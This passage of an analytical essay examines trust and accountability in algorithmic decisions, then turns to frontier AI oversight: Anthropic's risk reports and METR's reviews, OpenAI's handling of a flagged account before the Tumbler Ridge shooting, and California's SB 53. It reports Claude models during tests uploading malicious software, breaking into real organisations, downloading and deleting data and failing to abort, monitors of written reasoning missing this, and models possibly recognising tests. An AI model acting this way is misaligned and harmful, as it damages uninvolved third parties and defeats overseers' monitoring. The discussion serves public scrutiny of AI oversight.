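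The result for appeals is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure rating was an average of seven questions, one of which asked, in effect, whether Kim could get a wrong decision corrected. People who had just read that Kim could appeal naturally gave higher answers to that question. The effect was 0.46 on that question but only 0.10 on whether Kim had a voice in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could send new information and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Participants thought an appeal helped, but on average they still didn't think it gave Kim a say.

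Appeals did even worse in an earlier experiment on social media moderation. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several appeal designs. Compared with having no appeal, none made people feel more in control, or see the decision as fairer or the system as more accountable or trustworthy. Many participants who wrote appeals went beyond the decision and objected to the system's inconsistency, to automation, or to content moderation itself, an objection that an appeal form can do little to resolve.

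The two experiments are hard to compare directly because one concerned a bank and the other a social media company. Their results may differ because Kim's experiment only promised people an appeal. People can imagine that a promised appeal will work, but those who have to write one notice how little they know about who will read it.

### When a person makes the decision

The finding on human oversight is awkward for organisations that present human approval as a safeguard, but it applies to a weak form of oversight. Kim's bank asked an employee to look only at cases in which the algorithm was unsure, so participants could reasonably conclude that nobody had looked at Kim's case.

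A later experiment gave the person a bigger role. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam had proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. The researchers interviewed 21 people who let their homes to holidaymakers, then showed each of 223 other participants one of eight versions of the scenario. In half of the versions, software assessed the address and a warning letter followed automatically. In the other half, a civil servant considered the software's output and decided whether to send the letter. The versions also differed in the type of model and in whether its data came from public records or cameras.

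This time the human made a clear difference. Participants rated the process 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided, though this comes from an exploratory analysis, not a preregistered test. They also thought the decision-maker was more competent and more honest. Their average rating of whether it cared about the people it judged rose from −1.68 to −0.49, but stayed below the midpoint.

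Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the human's role explains the contrast with the loan study, and they cite earlier research with mixed results. Wang and colleagues had a person supervise every automated decision and found no clear benefit. Nagtegaal studied public employees' views of their managers' decisions and found that combining a person with an algorithm could make the procedure seem fairer, but for complex tasks this happened only when participants saw the alternatives side by side. Real applicants get one decision from one process and hardly ever see the alternatives, so an experiment that shows them together may exaggerate how much applicants would notice the difference.

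In all of these studies, people rated a description of human involvement. An Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender also considered a system's output and decided what to do, so the same description would be accurate. The 2025 experiment shows that people value having a person in charge of the decision, but it didn't test whether they would still feel that way after learning how long the person spent on it.

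People may also prefer a human reviewer for a more self-interested reason. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people want control over an appeal because it improves their chances of winning, and that a human reviewer seems easier to influence than software. In their online study, participants with a stronger general desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human reviewers. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. If the theory is right, people's preference for human review is a poor guide to its accuracy, because people who did break the rules would also prefer a reviewer they could influence.

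### Publishing the algorithm or explaining the decision

A government can publish an algorithm for outsiders to inspect, or tell each person why the algorithm reached a particular result. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared these two kinds of transparency in two hypothetical cases. One was a refused visa, where the official had little discretion, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official had a lot. Explanations did more for trust than access to the algorithm, although the effects varied between the cases.

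Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Explanations again raised trust, but access to the algorithm mattered too. The evidence for explanations therefore looks fairly solid, but it is too early to tell governments that publishing their algorithms does nothing for trust. Publication also lets outsiders check for faults. Most welfare claimants will never read a model's code, but a journalist or a claimant's lawyer might read it and find a fault that affects thousands of people.

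The largest recent experiments used a mock version of a system through which the Dutch police give the public automated recommendations. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) first tested explanations of the procedure, of the reasons for a recommendation, and of both on a representative sample of 717 people. Every version increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that told participants exactly what to do to get the result they wanted. The researchers concluded that explanations in any form increase trust.

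### Agreement with the outcome

Trust also depends on something much simpler than procedure, which is whether people like the result. Researchers call the tendency to judge a process by what one gets from it "outcome favourability bias". Yurrita and colleagues tried to limit this bias by using an invented applicant, and everyone in their experiment read about a refusal. That was sensible for comparing safeguards, but the study can't show how much an appeal matters compared with getting the loan.

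In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 93 American Facebook users four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The posts were real, and most had divided opinion in a preliminary survey. The researchers picked each outcome at random and attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about each decision, such as whether Facebook should keep using the process, and the researchers added the answers into a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented.

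The expert panel scored 1.81 points more than the algorithm and 1.68 more than the jury. Agreement with the outcome was worth 1.87 points per step. If participants gave their opinions on a five-point scale, as people did in the preliminary survey, going from one end to the other is four steps:

4 × 1.87 = 7.48 points.

That is about four times the largest difference between any two processes. A decision that a user strongly agreed with would have raised Facebook's perceived legitimacy more than replacing its algorithm with a panel of experts.

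These figures probably overstate the role of outcomes in everyday moderation. Pan and colleagues chose divisive posts, and people have less reason to disagree about the removal of obvious spam. The researchers also described each process only briefly, so participants had little to judge it by. One of the five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with how the process handled the decision, which overlaps with whether they agreed with the decision itself. But the researchers got similar results when they analysed each question separately, so the overlap can't account for the whole effect.

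Supporters of procedural justice could reply that fair procedure matters most to people who lose. If so, the score should have depended less on agreement when the expert panel decided. There was no sign of this in the data, but 93 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The content of an explanation may also do little to soften a bad outcome. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, summarise an experiment that compared five styles of explanation, one of which reported the results of an audit of the system. Participants' judgements of fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation. An organisation that answers a complaint by citing its own audits is therefore unlikely to satisfy the person it decided against.

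This seems to contradict MacCoun's account of the New Jersey arbitration hearings, in which litigants rated telling their side of the story above winning. The litigants had been in real accidents, though, and had something to tell. Pan and colleagues' participants were bystanders, so they mostly had the result to go on. Litigants might also rather say they wanted a hearing than say they wanted money. The two findings leave open how much procedure matters to the people a decision affects. Finding out would take an experiment with real claimants, some of whom win and some of whom lose.

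### People who lost a post or an account

A few studies have asked people about real decisions that affected them. In the survey of Reddit users by Jhaver and colleagues, 37% didn't understand why moderators had removed their post and 29% expressed some frustration. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair, and so were those who had read the community's guidelines. As in the research on users' later conduct, the moderators chose whom to give explanations to, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. People who read guidelines may also already have more respect for rules. Still, it is encouraging that the link appears among people whose own posts had just been removed.

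Losing an account can be far worse, because some people earn their living through one. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* draws on interviews with people whom the platforms had removed. Transgender users and sex workers in particular faced serious obstacles when they tried to recover their accounts, and found the appeals opaque and unjust. In one metaphor in the study, the algorithm is police officer, jury and judge. Interviews like these can reveal obstacles that an experimenter wouldn't think to put in a scenario, though they can't show how common the problem is.

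The Next Web (2026) describes a woman who lost her Meta accounts after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. An experiment might reduce all of this to one sentence saying that she could appeal.

Participants spent a median of 7 minutes and 41 seconds on Kim's case and earned about $1.50. They didn't have to find old payslips or pay rent while a bank considered an objection, and they didn't learn whether the refusal was a mistake or what happened if Kim appealed. The people in the Robodebt cases knew or could find out that they had reported their income correctly, and many learned over months that the department would not listen. An invented scenario can measure people's first impression of a procedure, but trust after a wrongful debt depends on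 how the procedure turns out.

This could bias the results in either direction. People whose rent depends on a decision may care more about the outcome than volunteers do, which would make procedure matter less. They may also care more about being heard, because they know something the decision-maker doesn't. In workshops for *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) asked members of communities that had had trouble with moderation to design something better. Participants wanted clearer communication, more compassion and a role in the process for people like them, whereas most experiments offer only a different kind of form.

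### The placebo objection

A review procedure might act like a placebo, raising people's trust in an organisation that goes on making the same mistakes. MacCoun's warning about manipulation covers organisations that do this on purpose, but an organisation could also do it in good faith if it took rising trust as proof that its procedure worked.

Some of the evidence above fits this worry well. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may trust a recommendation more because they see the government trying to explain it, regardless of what the explanation is. In Grimmelikhuijsen's experiment, transparency about the algorithm also raised trust in the human decision-maker to some extent. Participants in the loan study thought Kim's bank was better at correcting mistakes when they read that it allowed appeals, although they did not know whether any appeal had succeeded.

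*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychological research to explain why people's perception of a system's fairness can differ from its formal fairness. People examine the information they receive when they have the time and motivation, but otherwise they rely on superficial cues, which could include the length of a letter or the presence of an appeal button. As a result, people can judge an unfair system to be fair, or think a system unjust even though it meets a technical standard of fairness.

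It can be reasonable to trust an organisation because it explains its decisions. An office that has to write down its reasons may notice when it has none, and one that expects appeals has more cause to be careful. If agencies that explain their decisions also tend to make better ones, people who trust them are making a sensible guess. That guess becomes less reliable when software can write a polite and plausible letter for every case, because the letter no longer shows that anyone made an effort.

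The negative ratings for Kim's voice, and the failure of every appeal design that Vaccaro and colleagues tested in 2020, suggest that many people recognize when a right to appeal is only formal. So the objection shows that we can't learn whether procedures work as placebos from a study that measures only trust, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

### Measuring trust and corrections together

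To find out, researchers would have to measure both trust and whether errors get corrected in the same experiment, with real decisions. Suppose a benefits agency is about to send 3,000 people letters stopping their payments, and randomly assigns each person one of three versions. The first is a curt notice. The second is courteous and explains in general terms how the agency uses data. The third is equally courteous but lists the employer and dates the decision was based on, so that the recipient can check them. All three mention the same right to appeal.

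An outside auditor, who doesn't know which letter each person received, later checks the cases against sources other than the agency's own file. The auditor has to include people who never appealed, because the agency's figures on successful appeals leave them out. Say that 100 of the 1,000 decisions in each group turn out to be wrong, and that reviewers correct three-quarters of the wrong decisions that reach them. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

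| Letter | Average trust (1 to 7) | Wrong decisions appealed | Wrong decisions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 4.0 | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Courteous but vague | 5.0 | 24 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Courteous and specific | 5.0 | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The second and third letters would score equally in a survey of trust, but the vague letter is worse than the curt one because it reassures people who ought to appeal. Measuring how often reviewers correct wrong decisions on appeal wouldn't reveal this either, because they correct 75% of them in every group.

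The researchers should also compare trust between people whose payments the agency stopped correctly and people whose payments it stopped by mistake. A good letter gives the second group a reason to doubt the decision, so their trust might well fall when they read it and recover only after the agency corrects the mistake. The researchers therefore have to survey them again after any appeal. If both groups trust the agency equally throughout, the letter hasn't helped them tell a right decision from a wrong one.

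Lindermayr and colleagues similarly argue for combining technical audits with the judgements of the people affected. Their project is at an early stage and has no results yet. Their technical criteria include whether a system treats different groups equally. An audit for equal treatment would miss a procedure that fails everyone equally, so it would also need to count corrected mistakes.

Such a trial would be much bigger than the experiments above. Even with 100 wrong decisions in each group, the difference between 30 corrections and 18 would be barely distinguishable from chance. The trial would also raise an ethical problem, because the auditor would learn that some people had wrongly lost their income. The agency would have to repay them as soon as the researchers had recorded whether they appealed, and offer emergency help in the meantime. But agencies rewrite their letters anyway, usually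 without testing them. They could first send a new version to a randomly chosen half of recipients, and pay an outsider to check a sample of the decisions in both halves.

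## Frontier AI laboratories: Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's flagged account

When a frontier AI laboratory concludes that its latest model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, outsiders have to examine the laboratory's reasoning to check that conclusion, and the laboratory holds most of the evidence. They cannot count mistakes, as an auditor could with a thousand stopped benefit payments, because a bad judgement may look the same as a good one until the catastrophe happens.

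The affected people are also hard to identify. An AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used a chatbot, and they cannot appeal against a "low" risk rating. But some internal decisions at laboratories have identifiable victims. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, decided not to tell the police about a user who, about eight months later, killed eight people in a Canadian town.

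### How Anthropic rates its own models

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote up what a new model could do and how the company would keep it safe, and colleagues commented. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the supporting documents with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors.

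In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report that the trust's appointees now hold a majority on the board. This is formally a stronger check than most companies accept. But Yoshino and Lemos, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, point out that the trust's governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override the trust. Outsiders can't tell how much the trustees could do if they disagreed with the chief executive.

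Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess its models' dangers and its safeguards. It began with a pilot in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Two other employees reviewed the pilot, as did METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR is the best-known outside evaluator, meaning an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or examines the developer's safety claims. Anthropic released both reviews with the report.

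Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is much longer, at 186 pages. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or takes actions that its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour. Anthropic lists weaknesses in its own case, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It also used Claude, the product under review, as one of the assessment's internal reviewers.

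In its risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered conversations with the company's contractors. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but its internal checks had not closed the gap sooner.

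The company also writes the standard by which it judges itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange between Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety. Calvin complained that the third version of the policy had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop, whatever competitors did, if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be right for a company facing competitors, but the trust, the board and METR have little to hold Anthropic to if it can drop a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome.

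### METR's qualified agreement

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change any conclusions.

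METR had seen more for its earlier reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it read a draft of the internal review and interviewed staff. For its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

The October reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models in July was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. This reasoning is much less reassuring about later models than about those in use in July, because Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable.

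Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A calculation with invented figures shows how much that second doubt matters. Suppose an outsider starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. The laboratory's methods give a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk really is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. After reading a "low" rating, she should believe it with a probability of

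(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.72 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 86%.

The report has raised the reviewer's confidence that the risk is low only from 80% to 86%. If the methods gave a false "low" only 5% of the time, the same rating would raise it to about 99%. So a reviewer can agree with the rating and still think the evidence for it is poor.

The internal version of the risk report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the published one, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would have had too much faith in one of the main safeguards. Anthropic may have had a good reason to omit the examples, because a list of what the monitors miss could help someone evade them. Readers would not know that the omission mattered if METR had not been able to tell them.

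In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which covers the danger of AI taking over the development of better AI. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary of the results counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version. This was a modest success for outside review, since METR caught a mistake that the internal reviewers had missed.

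### More access, and more blacked out

In mid-October Anthropic gave METR much better terms. In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) writes that six METR staff have company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up its veto over what the METR staff publish about risk but kept the right to redact.

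Three weeks later, Anthropic used that right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, and also a safety argument, because a method for faster AI research is dangerous no matter who has it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

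METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in public and in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, which is 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. The public statement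 matched the central estimate, but readers had no way of knowing how close that estimate was to two.

### Test runs against real organisations

The risk reports concern potential harm, but the four incidents Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 affected organisations that had no connection with the tests.

The tests were hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Anthropic gave the model a fictional story, a target machine and secret data to retrieve, and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name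 with its fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped after concluding that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems in January, after failing to abort its task.

The affected organisations learned of this from Anthropic, which had found the incidents in its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed the first three on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI revealed that some of its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch that contained the January incident. Staff found that batch in August while collecting material to show METR. Whoever the model attacked in January therefore waited about seven months to learn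 of it, and might have waited longer if no outsider had asked for the files. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In its summary of the incidents, Anthropic gives the victims one sentence, in which it says it has notified all of them. Notifying a company doesn't necessarily inform the people whose data the model downloaded, since they depend on that company to tell them. American law lets victims of hacking sue, but the main federal statute requires intentional access, and Anthropic did not mean its models to go online at all. A negligence claim would fit the facts better, and Anthropic has made one easier to argue in one case by publishing the full Mythos 5 transcript. Few of the organisations described in earlier sections have released anything as damaging to themselves.

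Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over the summer. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, and thought Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the exercise. According to Mowshowitz, it also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, but later walked that letter back. In September it reported evidence against its first account. Researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and altered what the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to Claude's recklessness and biased reasoning, and accepts that it relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

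New monitors that read a model's written reasoning made the same mistake when Anthropic tested them. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on reasoning that treated everything as a simulation. Like the Minab reviewers, these monitors took their facts from the source they were supposed to check. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. The second claim is nearly right, but an outside tester can find such failures. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, caught Mythos 5 misbehaving, though only in tests the institute ran itself, and published a report on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting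 incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

People harmed by a model in ordinary use have no procedure designed for them either. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel, another Oversight Board member, finds nothing about appeals or remedies in the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to shape Claude's values. She asks for notice, explanations and a way to contest harmful outputs, for users and for anyone else the model may affect. The constitution was written mainly to train a model, so a complaints procedure may belong in another document, but her demand is valid wherever the company puts it.

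### How independent is METR?

Anthropic's arrangement with METR depends on Anthropic's consent. In October, Evelyn Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach to independent evaluation would create "meaningful oversight". Aswad is a law professor who sits on the Oversight Board, so she knows from experience how much oversight depends on the terms a company sets for its overseers.

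Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these METR staff.

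Krywko interviewed two more sceptics for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that evaluators who work inside a company soon make friends they don't want to criticise. He also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. It is hard to see how auditors could have that access without risking such friendships. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects commercial and political interests to decide what gets redacted. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not redact a finding for being unfavourable.

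In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and others proposed that laboratories use several evaluation organisations, none of which is owned by a laboratory, does other significant business with one, or is paid according to its findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the forum's twelve members share personnel and grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. If so, hiring several of them would add fewer independent opinions than it appears to. But people who worry about AI catastrophe have no obvious motive to play it down. There is more reason to suspect that they would neglect harms that interest them less.

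METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its friendships are, and that evidence is mixed. METR has twice told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. It also agreed with the company's overall rating in May, October and November, though the rating may have been correct each time. No case has yet tested how METR would behave if it thought the risk was high, or how Anthropic would respond. METR can question the company and publish a judgement, but it cannot impose consequences, so it is only part of a forum in Bovens's terms. It has wide access for eight weeks to investigate the hacking incidents. It needs Anthropic's agreement to continue after that, although Anthropic says it will allow as long as METR thinks necessary.

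### The account OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to DW, she then went to a local secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life. At least 25 people were injured, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

Over several days the previous June, she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the conversations and passed them to staff. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and some urged the company to do so. Its leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account that month, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) confirms. None of these reports names the person who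 made the final decision.

The company's rule was to contact the police only about a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and it concluded that her messages did not meet that standard. The attack was about eight months away, so under the "imminent" requirement even a reviewer who had foreseen exactly what she would do might not have been allowed to contact the police.

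OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The bereaved families and the rest of the public learned of the earlier decision only when The Wall Street Journal revealed it later in February, so nobody in the town could have questioned it before then. The only outsider who knew anything was the user, who knew that she had lost her account.

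A report to the police might not have prevented the killings. Israel National News reports that officers already knew her, had visited the home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms. The police therefore had plenty of warning without OpenAI, but they were also best placed to understand the messages, because they knew about the guns and OpenAI's staff presumably didn't.

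### New rules, an apology and lawsuits

By 26 February OpenAI had changed its rules and said that under the new ones it would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). OpenAI also promised the federal government further steps. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026). He had already asked for a national threshold to replace each company's own.

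It is hard to tell what changed. In an April blog post, quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This is nearly the old wording. Staff may now interpret "imminent" more loosely, or follow detailed guidance that the company hasn't published, but a reader comparing the two sentences could not predict that only one would lead to a call to the police.

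Relatives and survivors can put their questions to a court. A first group of lawsuits came in April, and more followed by early September. The newer ones allege that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. OpenAI responded to the first group by saying that it had a "zero tolerance" policy towards the use of its tools for violence and had strengthened its safeguards. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page on which the American law firm Edelson invites families to get in touch, asks whether the company's policies took account of the danger of reporting too little, or only of reporting too much. A lawsuit could compel OpenAI to produce the staff discussion that would answer this, but the process is slow and adversarial, and it became available only after people had died.

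### The privacy case for a high threshold

There is a serious argument for keeping the threshold high. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. They write crime novels, vent about a violent father or describe thoughts that frighten them, and almost none of these people will hurt anyone.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's staff read 10,000 flagged accounts a year that describe violence, and that 10 of these users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, staff report 8 of the attackers and 5% of the 9,990 harmless users to the police. The police receive about 508 names, and fewer than 2% of them belong to attackers. Under a looser rule, staff report 9 of the attackers and 30% of the harmless users, or about 2,997 people. Compared with the strict rule, this sends the police to one more attacker and about 2,500 more harmless people.

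For some users, an armed officer at the door during a mental health crisis would be dangerous. Others would hear about such visits and stop confiding in the chatbot, and if they also stopped looking for help, the rule could lead to deaths that nobody would count. A reported user is also a person affected by the decision. She may never learn why the police came, and if the company mistook her short story for a plan, she has no obvious way to correct the mistake.

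But one attacker may kill eight people, and many people would accept a large number of unnecessary visits to prevent that. The privacy argument is also weaker for messages that staff have already read, although passing them to the state is a further and more serious intrusion. It is strongest for routine flags. An account that a dozen employees argue about is not routine, and a company could refer a handful of those each year without coming close to the looser rule in the example. The argument justifies a demanding standard, but it doesn't justify OpenAI setting that standard alone and applying it without outside review.

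### Outside review of one process but not the other

Anthropic let an outside expert read most of its case and publish an opinion. The opinion was critical, and the public learned from it that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed. No outsider took part in OpenAI's decision about the flagged account. Some employees had argued for calling the police, but nobody outside the company knew this until a journalist found out.

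The two cases concern different kinds of decision, so they don't show that Anthropic is the more accountable company. METR assessed a claim about whole models at a time Anthropic had chosen, whereas OpenAI's staff had to judge one person from a few days of messages. METR's reviews of catastrophic risk would not have covered a decision like that at either company, and the published accounts of Anthropic's risk reports don't describe how Anthropic handles a user who writes about shooting people.

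Appeals wouldn't have helped either. Content moderation boards and dispute bodies act when somebody complains, and the people in danger in Tumbler Ridge did not know they had anything to complain about. An outside auditor would have had to look without being asked, for instance by reading a random sample of the accounts that OpenAI had banned for violent content but not reported. A sample of one in twenty would have had a 5% chance of including her account. Even if it didn't, the auditor might have noticed from the other accounts that OpenAI was reading "imminent" too strictly.

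## Laws and proposals for outside oversight of frontier AI

The woman whose housing benefit stopped could at least appeal, because the city had made a decision about her. A laboratory that releases a model adds a small risk to billions of lives without making a decision about anyone in particular, and nobody can list in advance who will suffer if something goes wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 1% of humanity. Each person's added risk of dying is

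0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Few people would take a day off work to contest a one-in-a-million risk of dying from the release. But across 8 billion people, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 80 million people, and no laboratory could compensate their families. Otherwise nobody dies, so nobody has a death to complain about.

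People who call for outside oversight of frontier AI may want individual redress, representation or expert checking. Individual redress lets an identified person challenge a decision or claim compensation for harm, which suits a user whose account a laboratory closed or a company whose servers a model broke into. Representation gives the people who will bear a risk some say before anyone takes it, through elected officials, a council or an assembly. Expert checking has specialists examine a laboratory's claims on the public's behalf, as METR did with Anthropic's. Specialists may find that a safeguard doesn't work, but their training doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

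### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's law mainly supports expert checking. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise the results when they release a model. The law sets no required level of safety for models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it also sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with the risks.

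More sensitive information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and all frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, according to the law firm DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* adds that the office will write an annual, anonymised summary for the governor and legislature.

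Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports, but it "may" review the public's. Developers must give people a way to contact them but don't have to answer. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which reach $1 million according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

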